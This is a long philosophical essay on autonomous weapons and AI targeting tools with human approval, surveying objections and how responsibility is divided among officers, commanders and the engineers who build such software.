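In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections that they think justify the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons. One is that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules. It takes perception and imagination to see when a rule applies and when a case is an exception, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. Modern detectors learn from examples instead of written rules, which weakens the objection somewhat, but training a detector to recognise launchers does not teach it when it is right to attack one.

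Their other objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. Suppose a man longs to kill members of an ethnic group and joins the army when his country has a just cause for war against them. He follows orders and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still find something wrong with what he does, and would think worse of an army that had a policy of recruiting such men. Purves and colleagues think autonomous weapons have a related defect, because a weapon cannot treat anything as a reason for acting, including the danger an enemy poses.

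Landmines don't act for reasons either, and armies have long used them. The three philosophers answer that an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, whereas an ordinary landmine does not. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians could still be better, all things considered, than one that kills whoever steps on it. They think the lack of right reasons always counts against an autonomous weapon, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. Leveringhaus points to a deeper disagreement among philosophers, some of whom judge a killing by the killer's intentions and others by whether the victim had made himself liable to attack. The objection has little force for those who look only at the victim.

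The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller disputes that autonomous weapons decide anything. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on his work, replies that such weapons transform the role of human decision-makers, whether or not the machine decides as a person would. Software with an approval step also transforms that role, because the detector has already narrowed the officer's choice.

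Within that narrower role, an officer can still act for the right reasons. He acts for the reason that justifies the killing if he approves an attack because the launcher is about to fire on a town, but not if he approves it because the score is high and forty more nominations are waiting. The score is evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, which is only part of a reason to kill its crew. He also needs to know what the launcher is doing and why it matters, and he may not be able to learn this from a tool that shows only an image, a map position and a score.

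### Mercy

Under the law of war, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is walking back from a latrine with his rifle on his shoulder, but can also choose not to. Leveringhaus bases his objection on this freedom. He notes that soldiers have often held their fire even under orders, whereas an autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a person. Removing people from the moment of attack therefore makes it impossible to revise the decision to kill.

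Human Rights Watch adds that such weapons could not read subtle human behaviour or talk to someone to calm a situation, so they could not ensure that lethal force was a last resort. This point is strongest for policing and for soldiers at a checkpoint. In combat, the law generally allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters without first trying to calm them down.

Leveringhaus raises the main difficulties himself. Enemy soldiers have no right to be spared in combat, so a machine that shows no mercy does not wrong them. He answers that pity and mercy can still be good reasons not to kill. A harder problem is that if nobody owes the enemy mercy, saving many lives could outweigh the loss of it. Leveringhaus accepts this and concludes only that defenders of autonomous weapons must show large humanitarian gains. Another difficulty is that a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target may also kill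 an unlawful one, which Ronald Arkin hopes machines will prevent.

Approval quite directly answers the objection that software cannot show mercy, because the officer can reject the strike. But he must be free to reject a lawful target without having to point to an error, and he must look at the target shortly before the attack. If he approves a target at noon and the missile arrives at six, someone else must be able to call it off. An officer who has approved every launcher within a marked area cannot spare a crew he never sees. An officer hundreds of miles away can reject a strike, but he usually cannot talk to the people on his screen or accept their surrender.

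### A human order that went wrong

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it.

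He thinks handing such decisions to machines would be a mistake. He grants that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he wants a person to make the decision, with AI informing it. He says autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but close combat on the ground is different. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to use context to infer which it is.

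That argument about context is serious, but the incident gives it little support. Ramos had good sources, trained men and every reason to get the decision right, but he still got it wrong. Someone who favours autonomous weapons could use the same incident to argue that human judgement is unreliable. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses two more human failures, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the shooting down of two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort. The embassy strike should have been the easier decision, since the intended target was known and could not move. A government investigation of one accident found that 130 human errors had contributed to it.

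Ramos's account does support building software that informs an officer. It also shows that an officer who doesn't rubber-stamp strikes can still approve the wrong target, as Ramos did because all his sources agreed. An officer with one drone feed and one score has less to compare. A tool that merges several sources could expose a contradiction between them or hide it behind a single high-confidence label, depending on how engineers build it.

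Those who want people to keep making the decisions can point to Ramos, who had authority, understood what had happened and immediately took responsibility for it, which no machine could have done.

### What the public thinks

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has tried to base an objection on public feeling. He believes most people are revolted by the idea of sending a robot to kill someone. He argues that an army that ignores this revulsion shows disrespect, because shared conventions partly determine what counts as disrespect, as with the treatment of corpses.

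Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, accepts the argument but thinks it gives only a weak reason against the weapons. He imagines an enemy whose religion teaches that copper contaminates the soul. An army has some reason to use copper-free bullets if they work just as well, but that reason is outweighed if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Dean also doubts the evidence of revulsion. In a 2013 American survey, 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, but nobody asked them why. In a 2021 survey, about 61% were opposed, and two-thirds of those, or about 40% of all respondents, said the weapons would cross a moral line.

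*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives more detail, drawing on an Ipsos survey conducted between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses involved no lethal force: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

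The table gives average ratings of the lethal uses in four of the countries. The last column shows how much people agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| | Identify air-strike targets | Suggest attack options | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
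| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system received the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) People endorsed the principle that machines should never decide alone, yet on average they rated a machine that does so as more appropriate than not. The wording may partly explain this, since the question described a defence system. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

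People who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive of its military uses, and people more willing to accept military force were somewhat more supportive. Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with support across the six uses taken together, though people who held that view tended to rate the autonomous system lower.

These results fit the idea that people value human approval, but they don't measure how much. None of the questions described a person approving each engagement. In the United States, the autonomous system rated half a point lower than suggesting attack options, but the uses also differed in other ways, so the drop may have several causes. Many people had no view, and in France about a third gave the autonomous system no rating. Interviews ended two days after the American campaign against Iran began, too early for most respondents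 to have reacted to the strike on the school in Minab. The survey also didn't cover Iran, Somalia or Ukraine, where people have lived under the kind of strikes it asked about.

This survey counts against Sparrow's premise, because ratings around or above the middle of the scale do not look like widespread revulsion. A company can also use such surveys to estimate what voters in its customers' countries are likely to tolerate. But surveys cannot show whether killing by machine is wrong, since a majority can approve of a wrongful weapon or recoil from a harmless one. An army that keeps an approval step out of respect for public feeling should make sure the approver does what the public thinks he does.

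### Easier wars and more strikes

Leaders who can attack without risking their own soldiers may attack more often. Leveringhaus thinks this is hard to establish, because nobody can rerun history without a given weapon. Nobody knows, for instance, whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have gone to war without nuclear weapons. He adds that a rise in the number of wars would not by itself count against the weapons if the extra wars were just. That is logically fair, but it will not reassure an engineer who has no control over which wars the customer fights.

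Leveringhaus worries more about small, secret attacks. A stealthy autonomous weapon could enter another country and destroy a military site or research facility without needing to contact its operator. The public would have little chance to learn of the attack or hold anyone to account for it.

Approval does almost nothing to stop leaders from going to war more readily. The approver may sit in safety, and nobody asks him whether the war is just. He may approve only accurate and lawful strikes in a war that should never have begun. Schwarz argues that debates about responsible AI concentrate on legal compliance, and that people should ask instead whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. An engineer cannot answer that question by requiring human approval of each strike.

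Requiring approval for each attack makes some covert missions harder, because the weapon must stay in contact with someone. But it also removes a danger that Leveringhaus compares to landmines. An autonomous submarine might keep hunting for targets after a war ends because nobody can reach it to switch it off. If it needs approval for every attack, it stops attacking when it loses contact.

Faster software also leads armies to strike more, and enough extra strikes can cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate. Human approval limits the number of strikes only as long as each review takes time. An officer who spends ten minutes on each nominated target can review 72 in a twelve-hour shift. If commanders want 720, they can assign ten officers or cut each review to one minute, and an army that bought the software for its speed will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

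Human approval may encourage more dangerous strikes. Leveringhaus reports a hypothesis that precision weapons have made armies more reckless, because commanders trust the weapons enough to attack in crowded cities where accidents are bound to happen. Commanders could come to trust approval in the same way, and order riskier attacks because they assume someone has checked.

### Spread to worse users

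Targeting software can reach people its makers never meant to help. Governments share it with allies, spies steal it, and rivals imitate what they see working. A detector that finds an invader's rocket launchers can be retrained to find the defender's. Even an engineer who trusts the customer therefore has to think about who will have the software in ten years.

Defenders of the work can reply that the technology has already spread, so one engineer's refusal will not keep the idea from anyone. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists weapons with autonomous functions that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades, including the Phalanx, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and Harpy-type loitering munitions.

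The reply is weaker when the engineer is adding something new. Dean notes that fully autonomous weapons were for a long time either defensive or aimed at equipment such as radar, and that autonomous drones have now reportedly attacked people for the first time. Software that picks out individual people cheaply and reliably would give a repressive government an ability that Phalanx does not. The worry is smaller for a tool that recognises incoming missiles, since even a bad government would mostly use it to shoot them down.

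Requiring human approval of each strike offers little protection if the software spreads, because whoever obtains it can remove the approval step, however well-meaning the first customer was.

The table below sets out how far approval of every engagement answers each objection.

| Objection | Does approval remove it? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Killing by machine offends dignity | Largely | The approver considers the people under attack as well as the score |
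| A machine cannot act for the right reasons | Largely | The approver knows what justifies this attack and approves for that reason |
| A machine cannot show mercy | Partly | The approver looks shortly before the attack and may spare a lawful target |
| The public is revolted by machine killing | Largely, where the revulsion exists | The approver really decides, as the public assumes |
| War becomes easier to start | No | None, because the approver has no say in going to war |
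| Strikes multiply | Only by slowing them | Commanders protect the time for each review |
| Weapons go on attacking after a war | Yes | Every engagement needs fresh approval |
| The technology spreads to worse users | No | Each new user would have to keep the approval step |

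## What share of a killing belongs to the people who write the software

An engineer could accept all of these objections and still think they concern other people, since engineers choose neither the wars nor the targets. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, answers with the example of a man who loads a gun knowing that someone else will use it to kill an innocent person. The man shares in the crime although he never fires. But he knows what is about to happen, while a software engineer seldom knows who will die and may be one of hundreds who worked on the product.

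Suppose the drone-video tool gives a farm lorry a score of 0.9, the officer approves the attack, and it kills three farm workers who were loading hay. The officer should have noticed the hay. His approval may change what the engineers are responsible for, but it makes sense to work out their contribution first.

Responsibility for a killing is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If ten people plan and commit a murder together, each is fully responsible for it, and an eleventh would not reduce anyone's guilt. Also, no one is to blame unless somebody did wrong. If killing a launcher's crew to stop it from firing on a town is justified, an engineer whose detector helped has contributed to a killing but not to a wrong.

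### Contributing to someone else's wrong

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The contributor must act voluntarily, and she must know, or be someone who could and should have known, that her act may contribute and that what it contributes to is wrong. She need not want the wrong to happen.

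Lepora and Goodin (2017) distinguish complicity from joint wrongdoing, in which each participant is a "co-principal". *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to their book, applies the distinction to software. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to harm that others later do with it, and may or may not deserve blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, because they carry out part of the regime's plan. By the same reasoning, a contractor's engineer who tunes the detector for attacks he knows are aimed at civilians is also a co-principal.

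For those who only contribute to a wrong, blame depends partly on how essential the contribution was. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution if the murder could not easily have happened without it. A back-up assassin who never fires is only potentially essential, since he would have been needed only if the first assassin had failed. Closeness to the wrong also matters, and the last contribution generally counts for more than an earlier one. Blame also depends on whether the contributor could have reversed what she did, and whether she helped make the plan or merely went along with it.

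The guide writes the whole account as a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the wrong itself. Responsibility depends on how voluntary the act was and what the person knew or should have known. Nobody has a scale for these quantities, but invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose the strike on the farm workers has a badness of 100 and an engineer's contribution is 0.3. If she is fully responsible and shares no wrongful purpose, her blame is 30. If a good excuse for not knowing about the risk lowers her responsibility to 0.5, her blame is 15. If she could not have known, it is zero. If she wanted the farm workers dead, the second term would add to her blame.

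A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't responsible for it, so he deserves no blame. An engineer whose employer threatens to dismiss her is also under pressure, but that threat is a much weaker excuse than a gun.

Someone further from a killing can be more to blame than the person who carries it out. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

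Hugo Slim's 2013 review of *On Complicity and Compromise* calls the framework "a bit clunky" but useful. He stresses that the book sets a low threshold for having a case to answer, so that people notice early, before they are too committed to turn back. Someone with a case to answer may still have acted rightly overall. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. An engineer might likewise be complicit in some wrongful strikes and still be right to build the software, if it prevents enough others.

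Engineers can also be at fault themselves. If the person who trained the detector knew that it mistook lorries for launchers in snow and told nobody, she was negligent whether or not the officer was. Fichtelberg quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who observed that people blame someone for neglecting common precautions even when another person deliberately exploits the neglect. He rejects strict liability, which would hold engineers responsible for all harm however careful they were, because nearly everything an arms engineer designs is supposed to cause harm.

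### Taking part without making a difference

Suppose 200 people drew boxes on the detector's training footage, and leaving out any one person's boxes would not have changed a single nomination. On Lepora and Goodin's account, each labeller's contribution is minute. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks the size of a contribution is the wrong thing to measure. His Complicity Principle holds that people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (set out in full in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018).

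Kutz illustrates joint action with a picnic. One friend buys wine and another buys cheese, and each can say "we had a picnic" because each acted for the sake of the shared goal. He applies the idea to the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), he argues that each airman was implicated in the firestorm, although no single airman made a noticeable difference to it.

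Two of Kutz's cases come close to software work. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into landmines as well as consumer products. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company, however sceptical he is about its aims. In the other, Miriam, a pacifist, does Defense Department-funded research in a university laboratory on technology that is likely to end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

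Pauer-Studer accepts much of this but finds a weakness in how Kutz supports it. He suggests that people like Miriam cannot sustain such a divided view of their work, but she objects that some people rationalise well enough to do so easily. She proposes asking instead whether a person's description of the job is coherent, given what the organisation does. "I only do computer vision" is a poor description of training a model whose labels are "launcher" and "not launcher" for an army that will attack the launchers.

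Other philosophers object to Kutz dropping causation. An airman can be one of the causes of a fire that would have burned without him, so a principle that ignores causes may be unnecessary. And if taking part were all that mattered, the contractor's payroll clerk would be as accountable for the farm workers as the person who trained the detector. But Kutz calls participation a "threshold condition", which leaves room for degrees of blame among those who meet it.

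Lepora and Goodin are the better guide to how much blame someone deserves. Kutz better explains why "my part was too small to matter" is a bad excuse on a large project, because almost everyone could use it and the farm workers would still be dead.

### The detector, the screen and the library

The drone-video tool depends on at least three kinds of software work. One engineer trains the detector. A designer lays out the officer's approval screen. Years earlier, a programmer published a free, general-purpose image-processing library that the tool uses. Thousands of medical, farming and photography programs use the same library.

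| | Trains the detector | Designs the approval screen | Wrote the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| How essential | Very: without a detector there are no nominations | Partly: any screen would pass nominations on, but its layout affects which mistakes the officer notices | Hardly: the contractor could have used another library |
| How close to the strike | Close: her model produces the nomination | Closest: his screen is what the officer sees before deciding | Distant: several organisations and years lie between |
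| What they know or should know | The military purpose, and where the model fails | The military purpose, and how officers use the screen | That anyone may use the library for anything |
| Shared purpose | Finding launchers so that the army can attack them | The same | None with the army |

The trainer and the designer may both bear some blame for the farm workers' deaths, but which of them bears more depends on what went wrong. If the training footage contained almost no farm lorries and the trainer never tested for them, she is largely responsible for the false nomination. If the video clearly showed men loading hay but the designer gave the officer only a still with a coloured box over the lorry, more of the fault is his. Neither had a wrongful purpose, since both wanted the tool to find launchers, so any blame they deserve comes mostly from what they should have known.

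Even an accurate strike is wrong in an unjust war, and more testing would not prevent that wrong. The vehicle is a real launcher, the detector and the screen have worked correctly, and the men who die are defending their country. The trainer and the designer contribute to the wrong because they did their jobs well, and an engineer who supports the invasion also shares its purpose.

The library's author contributes very little to either wrong, and nothing about the work pointed to this use. On Kutz's account, too, the author has not joined the army's project. That can change if the contractor hires the author to make the library run faster on military drones, because the author then knows the purpose and is working towards it. Fichtelberg draws a similar line for "dual-use" equipment, which has both peaceful and military uses. He thinks designing it is wrong if the designers know that its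 main use will violate the principles of just war. That does not describe an author who learns from the news that one army, among thousands of users, has misused the library.

### Designs that outlast their purpose

John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, thinks the trainer and the designer should not do this work at all. He argues that weapons research is wrong, and he defines it to include research on the structures that weapons need to work (Forge 2014). That definition covers targeting software.

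Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), starts from the principle that harming people without justification is wrong. He thinks it follows that knowingly providing the means to harm, such as weapons, is also wrong unless the harm is justified. But a weapons researcher produces a design rather than a single weapon, and other people can build from the design long after the original need has passed. The researcher therefore cannot know that the harm will be justified.

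Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 to protect the Soviet Union and said in old age that he was distressed to see it used against peaceful people. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. By the time the Americans had working bombs, it was clear that Germany had no such programme. Szilard and others urged a demonstration on an uninhabited island, but the United States bombed two Japanese cities.

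Forge says the argument applies even to defensive or precise weapons. A missile shield can protect a peaceful country from attack or an aggressor from retaliation. A precise bomb helps a pilot hit a bridge and spare the hospital next to it, but it is equally useful to a pilot who wants to hit the hospital. The same is true of a detector that can tell the two apart.

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Forge holds weapons designers responsible for providing a means to kill, but for particular killings only if they had reason to expect their weapon to be used in that conflict. Paul Mauser's rifle of 1898 armed the units that murdered at least a million people in the Soviet Union after the German invasion, but Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for the murders. An engineer who kept improving Maven after the Iran campaign began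 in February 2026 would meet Forge's condition for that campaign, but one who left the project in 2018 probably would not.

Forge's argument fits software better than rifles in one way, because copying a trained detector costs almost nothing. It fits less well in another, because a detector becomes less accurate when the terrain or the enemy's vehicles change, as Maven's models did when they moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, while a rifle design from 1946 still works. Someone therefore has to keep retraining the detector, and that person can reconsider whether to continue.

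One reply is that people under attack need weapons, so somebody must design them. Forge partly agrees. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he allows an exception when there is strong assurance that the results will serve only as a just means in a just cause. He later suggested that scientists should do weapons research only under an immediate threat of aggression. They would keep the rights to their designs, license them to weapons makers until the threat passed, and have the remaining weapons destroyed. He admits that this may be utopian. The arrangement sounds more practical for software that a supplier hosts and can switch off, but the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after Google's contract ended.

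Timing is a bigger problem. Forge accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, but engineers had designed the tank before the invasion. The team that used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022 likewise relied on a project that was already five years old. If engineers wait for an immediate threat, the defenders may get their software too late.

Forge could answer that Soviet forces also used T-34s to suppress the East German uprising of 1953. But if nobody can know how a design will be used, nobody can rule out just uses either. He puts the burden of that uncertainty on the person who supplies the means to harm. His critics can reply that an engineer who refuses also puts people at risk, because they may later be unable to defend themselves. That reply defeats the case for a complete ban, but not his demand for assurance about future use, which few engineers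 on a general targeting platform could satisfy.

Jai Galliott, Forge's opponent in the 2021 debate, agrees that designers are responsible for uses they intended or could reasonably foresee. Unlike Forge, he concludes that engineers should stay and build in limits, because he thinks people who can reduce a problem have a duty to do so. A weapon could, for example, recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort an attack that someone had ordered. His case depends partly on the argument from replacement, which is about who would do the work if these engineers left.

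### Working for one side of an unjust war

Traditional just war theory would assign most engineers little blame. It holds that political leaders are responsible for starting a war, and that a soldier does no wrong by fighting in an unjust one as long as he obeys the rules of combat. If that is true of the soldier, it seems even truer of an engineer, who is further from both the fighting and the government.

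In *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers* (2013), the philosopher Jeff McMahan points out that soldiers do not decide whether their country goes to war, but do decide whether they will fight. He asks how it could be permissible to kill people who have done no wrong in order to achieve an unjust aim. The fact that those people are armed and dangerous does not justify killing them, because a police officer who tries to shoot a rampaging murderer is dangerous too, and the murderer has no right to shoot back.

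Soldiers can't rely on their government's judgement either. McMahan thinks no government is likely to judge its own wars more reliably than a well-informed, impartial and scrupulous individual. People who enlist let others use them as weapons without knowing whom they will have to kill, or why. An engineer does something similar by agreeing to improve whatever targeting tool the customer wants, for whichever war comes next. Fichtelberg adds that employees have no better claim than soldiers to the excuse of following orders. He notes that the Allies indicted Gustav Krupp, a civilian industrialist, at Nuremberg over Germany's wars of aggression. Krupp never stood trial because he was mentally unfit.

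In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011), McMahan argues that voters and taxpayers contribute almost nothing to a particular war, and so have a much weaker duty than soldiers to find out whether it is just. The library's author is in much the same position as a taxpayer. The detector's trainer is closer to the soldier, because she knows her model may run on every drone feed in the campaign. McMahan was asking whom an army may attack, which is a separate question from blame. He holds that nobody is liable to be killed if killing them would not reduce the threat, and software usually keeps working without its author.

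Engineers can object that they lack the information to judge whether a war is just. McMahan himself says that soldiers often lack the relevant facts and that even open democracies lie to them. Engineers may know even less, because they may work with old test footage, have no clearance to read strike reports, and learn about the war from newspapers. Well-informed people also disagree about whether particular wars are just.

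This objection excuses a good deal. On Lepora and Goodin's account, nobody should have known what they could not have found out, so an engineer deserves no blame for not knowing about one secret strike. But she can find out whom the customer has fought in the past twenty years, which governments her company sells to, and whether the customer publishes civilian casualty figures. McMahan observes that someone who joins the Sudanese army runs a greater moral risk than someone who joins the Swedish one. An engineer can compare customers the same way before she takes the job. If she knows secrecy will prevent her from learning how customers use her work, she accepts that risk when she signs. She also has less excuse than a soldier for staying once she has doubts, because she can usually resign, while the army can punish him for refusing to fight.

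Some critics demand more than resignation. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that an engineer at a technology company whose algorithm is used to target civilians in Gaza must resist or blow the whistle if the system facilitates genocide, and that silence is a failure of personal responsibility. This duty is hard to dispute when the engineer knows what the system is doing, but the argument gives less guidance to one who only suspects it and has no access to the evidence.

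### What the codes of ethics ask

Professional codes help define what an engineer should find out. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, asks members in its current code, adopted in 2018, to avoid harm and to make sure that any intentional harm is ethically justified. They should evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly and report signs of danger, and they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) tells members in its code to put the public's safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

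The trainer who keeps quiet about her detector's failures in snow violates both codes, but neither code settles whether she should be training it. The ACM code requires a justification for intentional harm but does not explain when killing in war is justified. The IEEE code does not specify whether "the public" includes civilians in a country that the customer is bombing. The ACM code is clearer, because it treats all people as stakeholders in computing.

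Fichtelberg made a similar complaint in 2006, when he found that engineering societies' codes ignored the particular problems of arms work. Contractors' own codes were no better. Lockheed Martin's *Setting the Standard* dealt only with ethical business practice. The code of SAIC, another large contractor, covered professional integrity and protecting clients' data. Neither discussed what customers did with the companies' products.

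Those two codes are now twenty years old, but interviews with commercial AI firms in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) show a similar emphasis. Asked about ethics, the firms mentioned bias, reliability, transparency and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. These all concern how well the product works, and an aggressor would also want most of them. None of the firms called the Pentagon's military use of AI an absolute deal-breaker, though one interviewee said the firm would probably draw the line at building "things of a uniquely military capability". That limit would rule out training the launcher detector but not writing the image-processing library.

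## How an approving person changes who is responsible

The officer who approved the strike on the farm workers could have rejected it. The engineers who built the drone-video tool might say that this makes both the decision and the blame his. If the tool had fired by itself, philosophers would have worried that nobody could fairly be blamed. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this the most important argument against autonomous weapons, although they reject it. The same worry gives armies a reason to want an approver, because there would at least be someone to hold responsible.

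### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

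Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory to be responsible for what it does. He calls this a responsibility gap. In his example, a lift in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

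The drone-video tool is a milder case if the contractor freezes the detector before delivery so that it doesn't learn in the field. Its engineers still cannot predict which lorry it will mistake for a launcher, but testers can measure how often it makes that mistake. Matthias discusses a similar program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its makers have tuned it to raise false alarms rather than miss tumours. He thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear beforehand. He also rejects having an expert check every result, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

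That objection applies only partly to targeting, because checking a nomination usually takes much less time than finding the target. A few officers can therefore review what the software finds, as long as nominations don't arrive faster than they can check them.

Robert Sparrow, who also made the argument from public revulsion, turned the gap into an objection to autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument has four premises:

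1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a machine that makes its own choices will do things they never predicted. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander cannot. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk of stray shells, but the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls what it does.
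4. The machine cannot, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He bases the first premise on respect, arguing that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone taking responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to take the blame.

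Sparrow is writing about future machines with something like their own beliefs and aims. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are more like artillery, so his argument does not apply to the Harpy or the Phalanx. He accepts too that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force avoids the problem for now. But he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and enemies learn to jam the link between the weapon and its operator.

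Sparrow sees a difficulty in assigning blame even when a person still approves each strike. Some fighter pilots may come to rely on a display in which AI marks other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the display is wrong and a pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, Sparrow doubts that the pilot is simply to blame. The officer who uses the drone-video tool is in much the same position.

### Commanders who take a risk

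Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the third premise. Under his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen if she didn't. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular vehicle. But without her order it would bomb nothing, so she controls whether anyone faces that risk.

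Himmelreich argues that controlling a risk is enough to make someone responsible for the result. Suppose a killer has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. He starts the machine and the first victim dies. He could not control which one died, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

The commander, unlike the killer, may mean well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision, by explaining it and perhaps apologising, but is to blame only if it was reckless or negligent.

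This is a good reply to Sparrow, but control is only one condition of responsibility. The commander also needs to know roughly how large the risk is. If the contractor told her the weapon attacks the wrong vehicle one time in a thousand, but the contractor's own tests showed one time in twenty, she had no way of knowing how large a risk she was taking. Much of the blame then moves to whoever hid the test results.

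Himmelreich leaves engineers aside, but his reasoning applies to them too. The person who sets the detector's threshold decides roughly how many farm lorries will reach the officer's screen, though not which ones.

### An error rate agreed in advance

Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge to explain how several people can be responsible for one system. Someone has to decide how reliable the bridge must be, given its cost and who would suffer if it fell. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the bridge's tolerance level. For example, the bridge might have to last a century and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and the official who inspected the bridge probably is too. But if a flood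 of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, it may be nobody's fault.

For an autonomous weapon, public authorities would have to set and enforce a standard, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions the standard allows. Each would be to blame for failing in their own duty.

Simpson and Müller accept that this leaves a gap of its own. If the standard allows a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 enemy fighters, and everyone has done their job, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death. They defend this provided that the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk is as low as the technology allows. They compare the civilians to villagers living below a new dam. The dam might collapse and drown the villagers, but they are better off if it prevents floods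 that were more likely to kill them.

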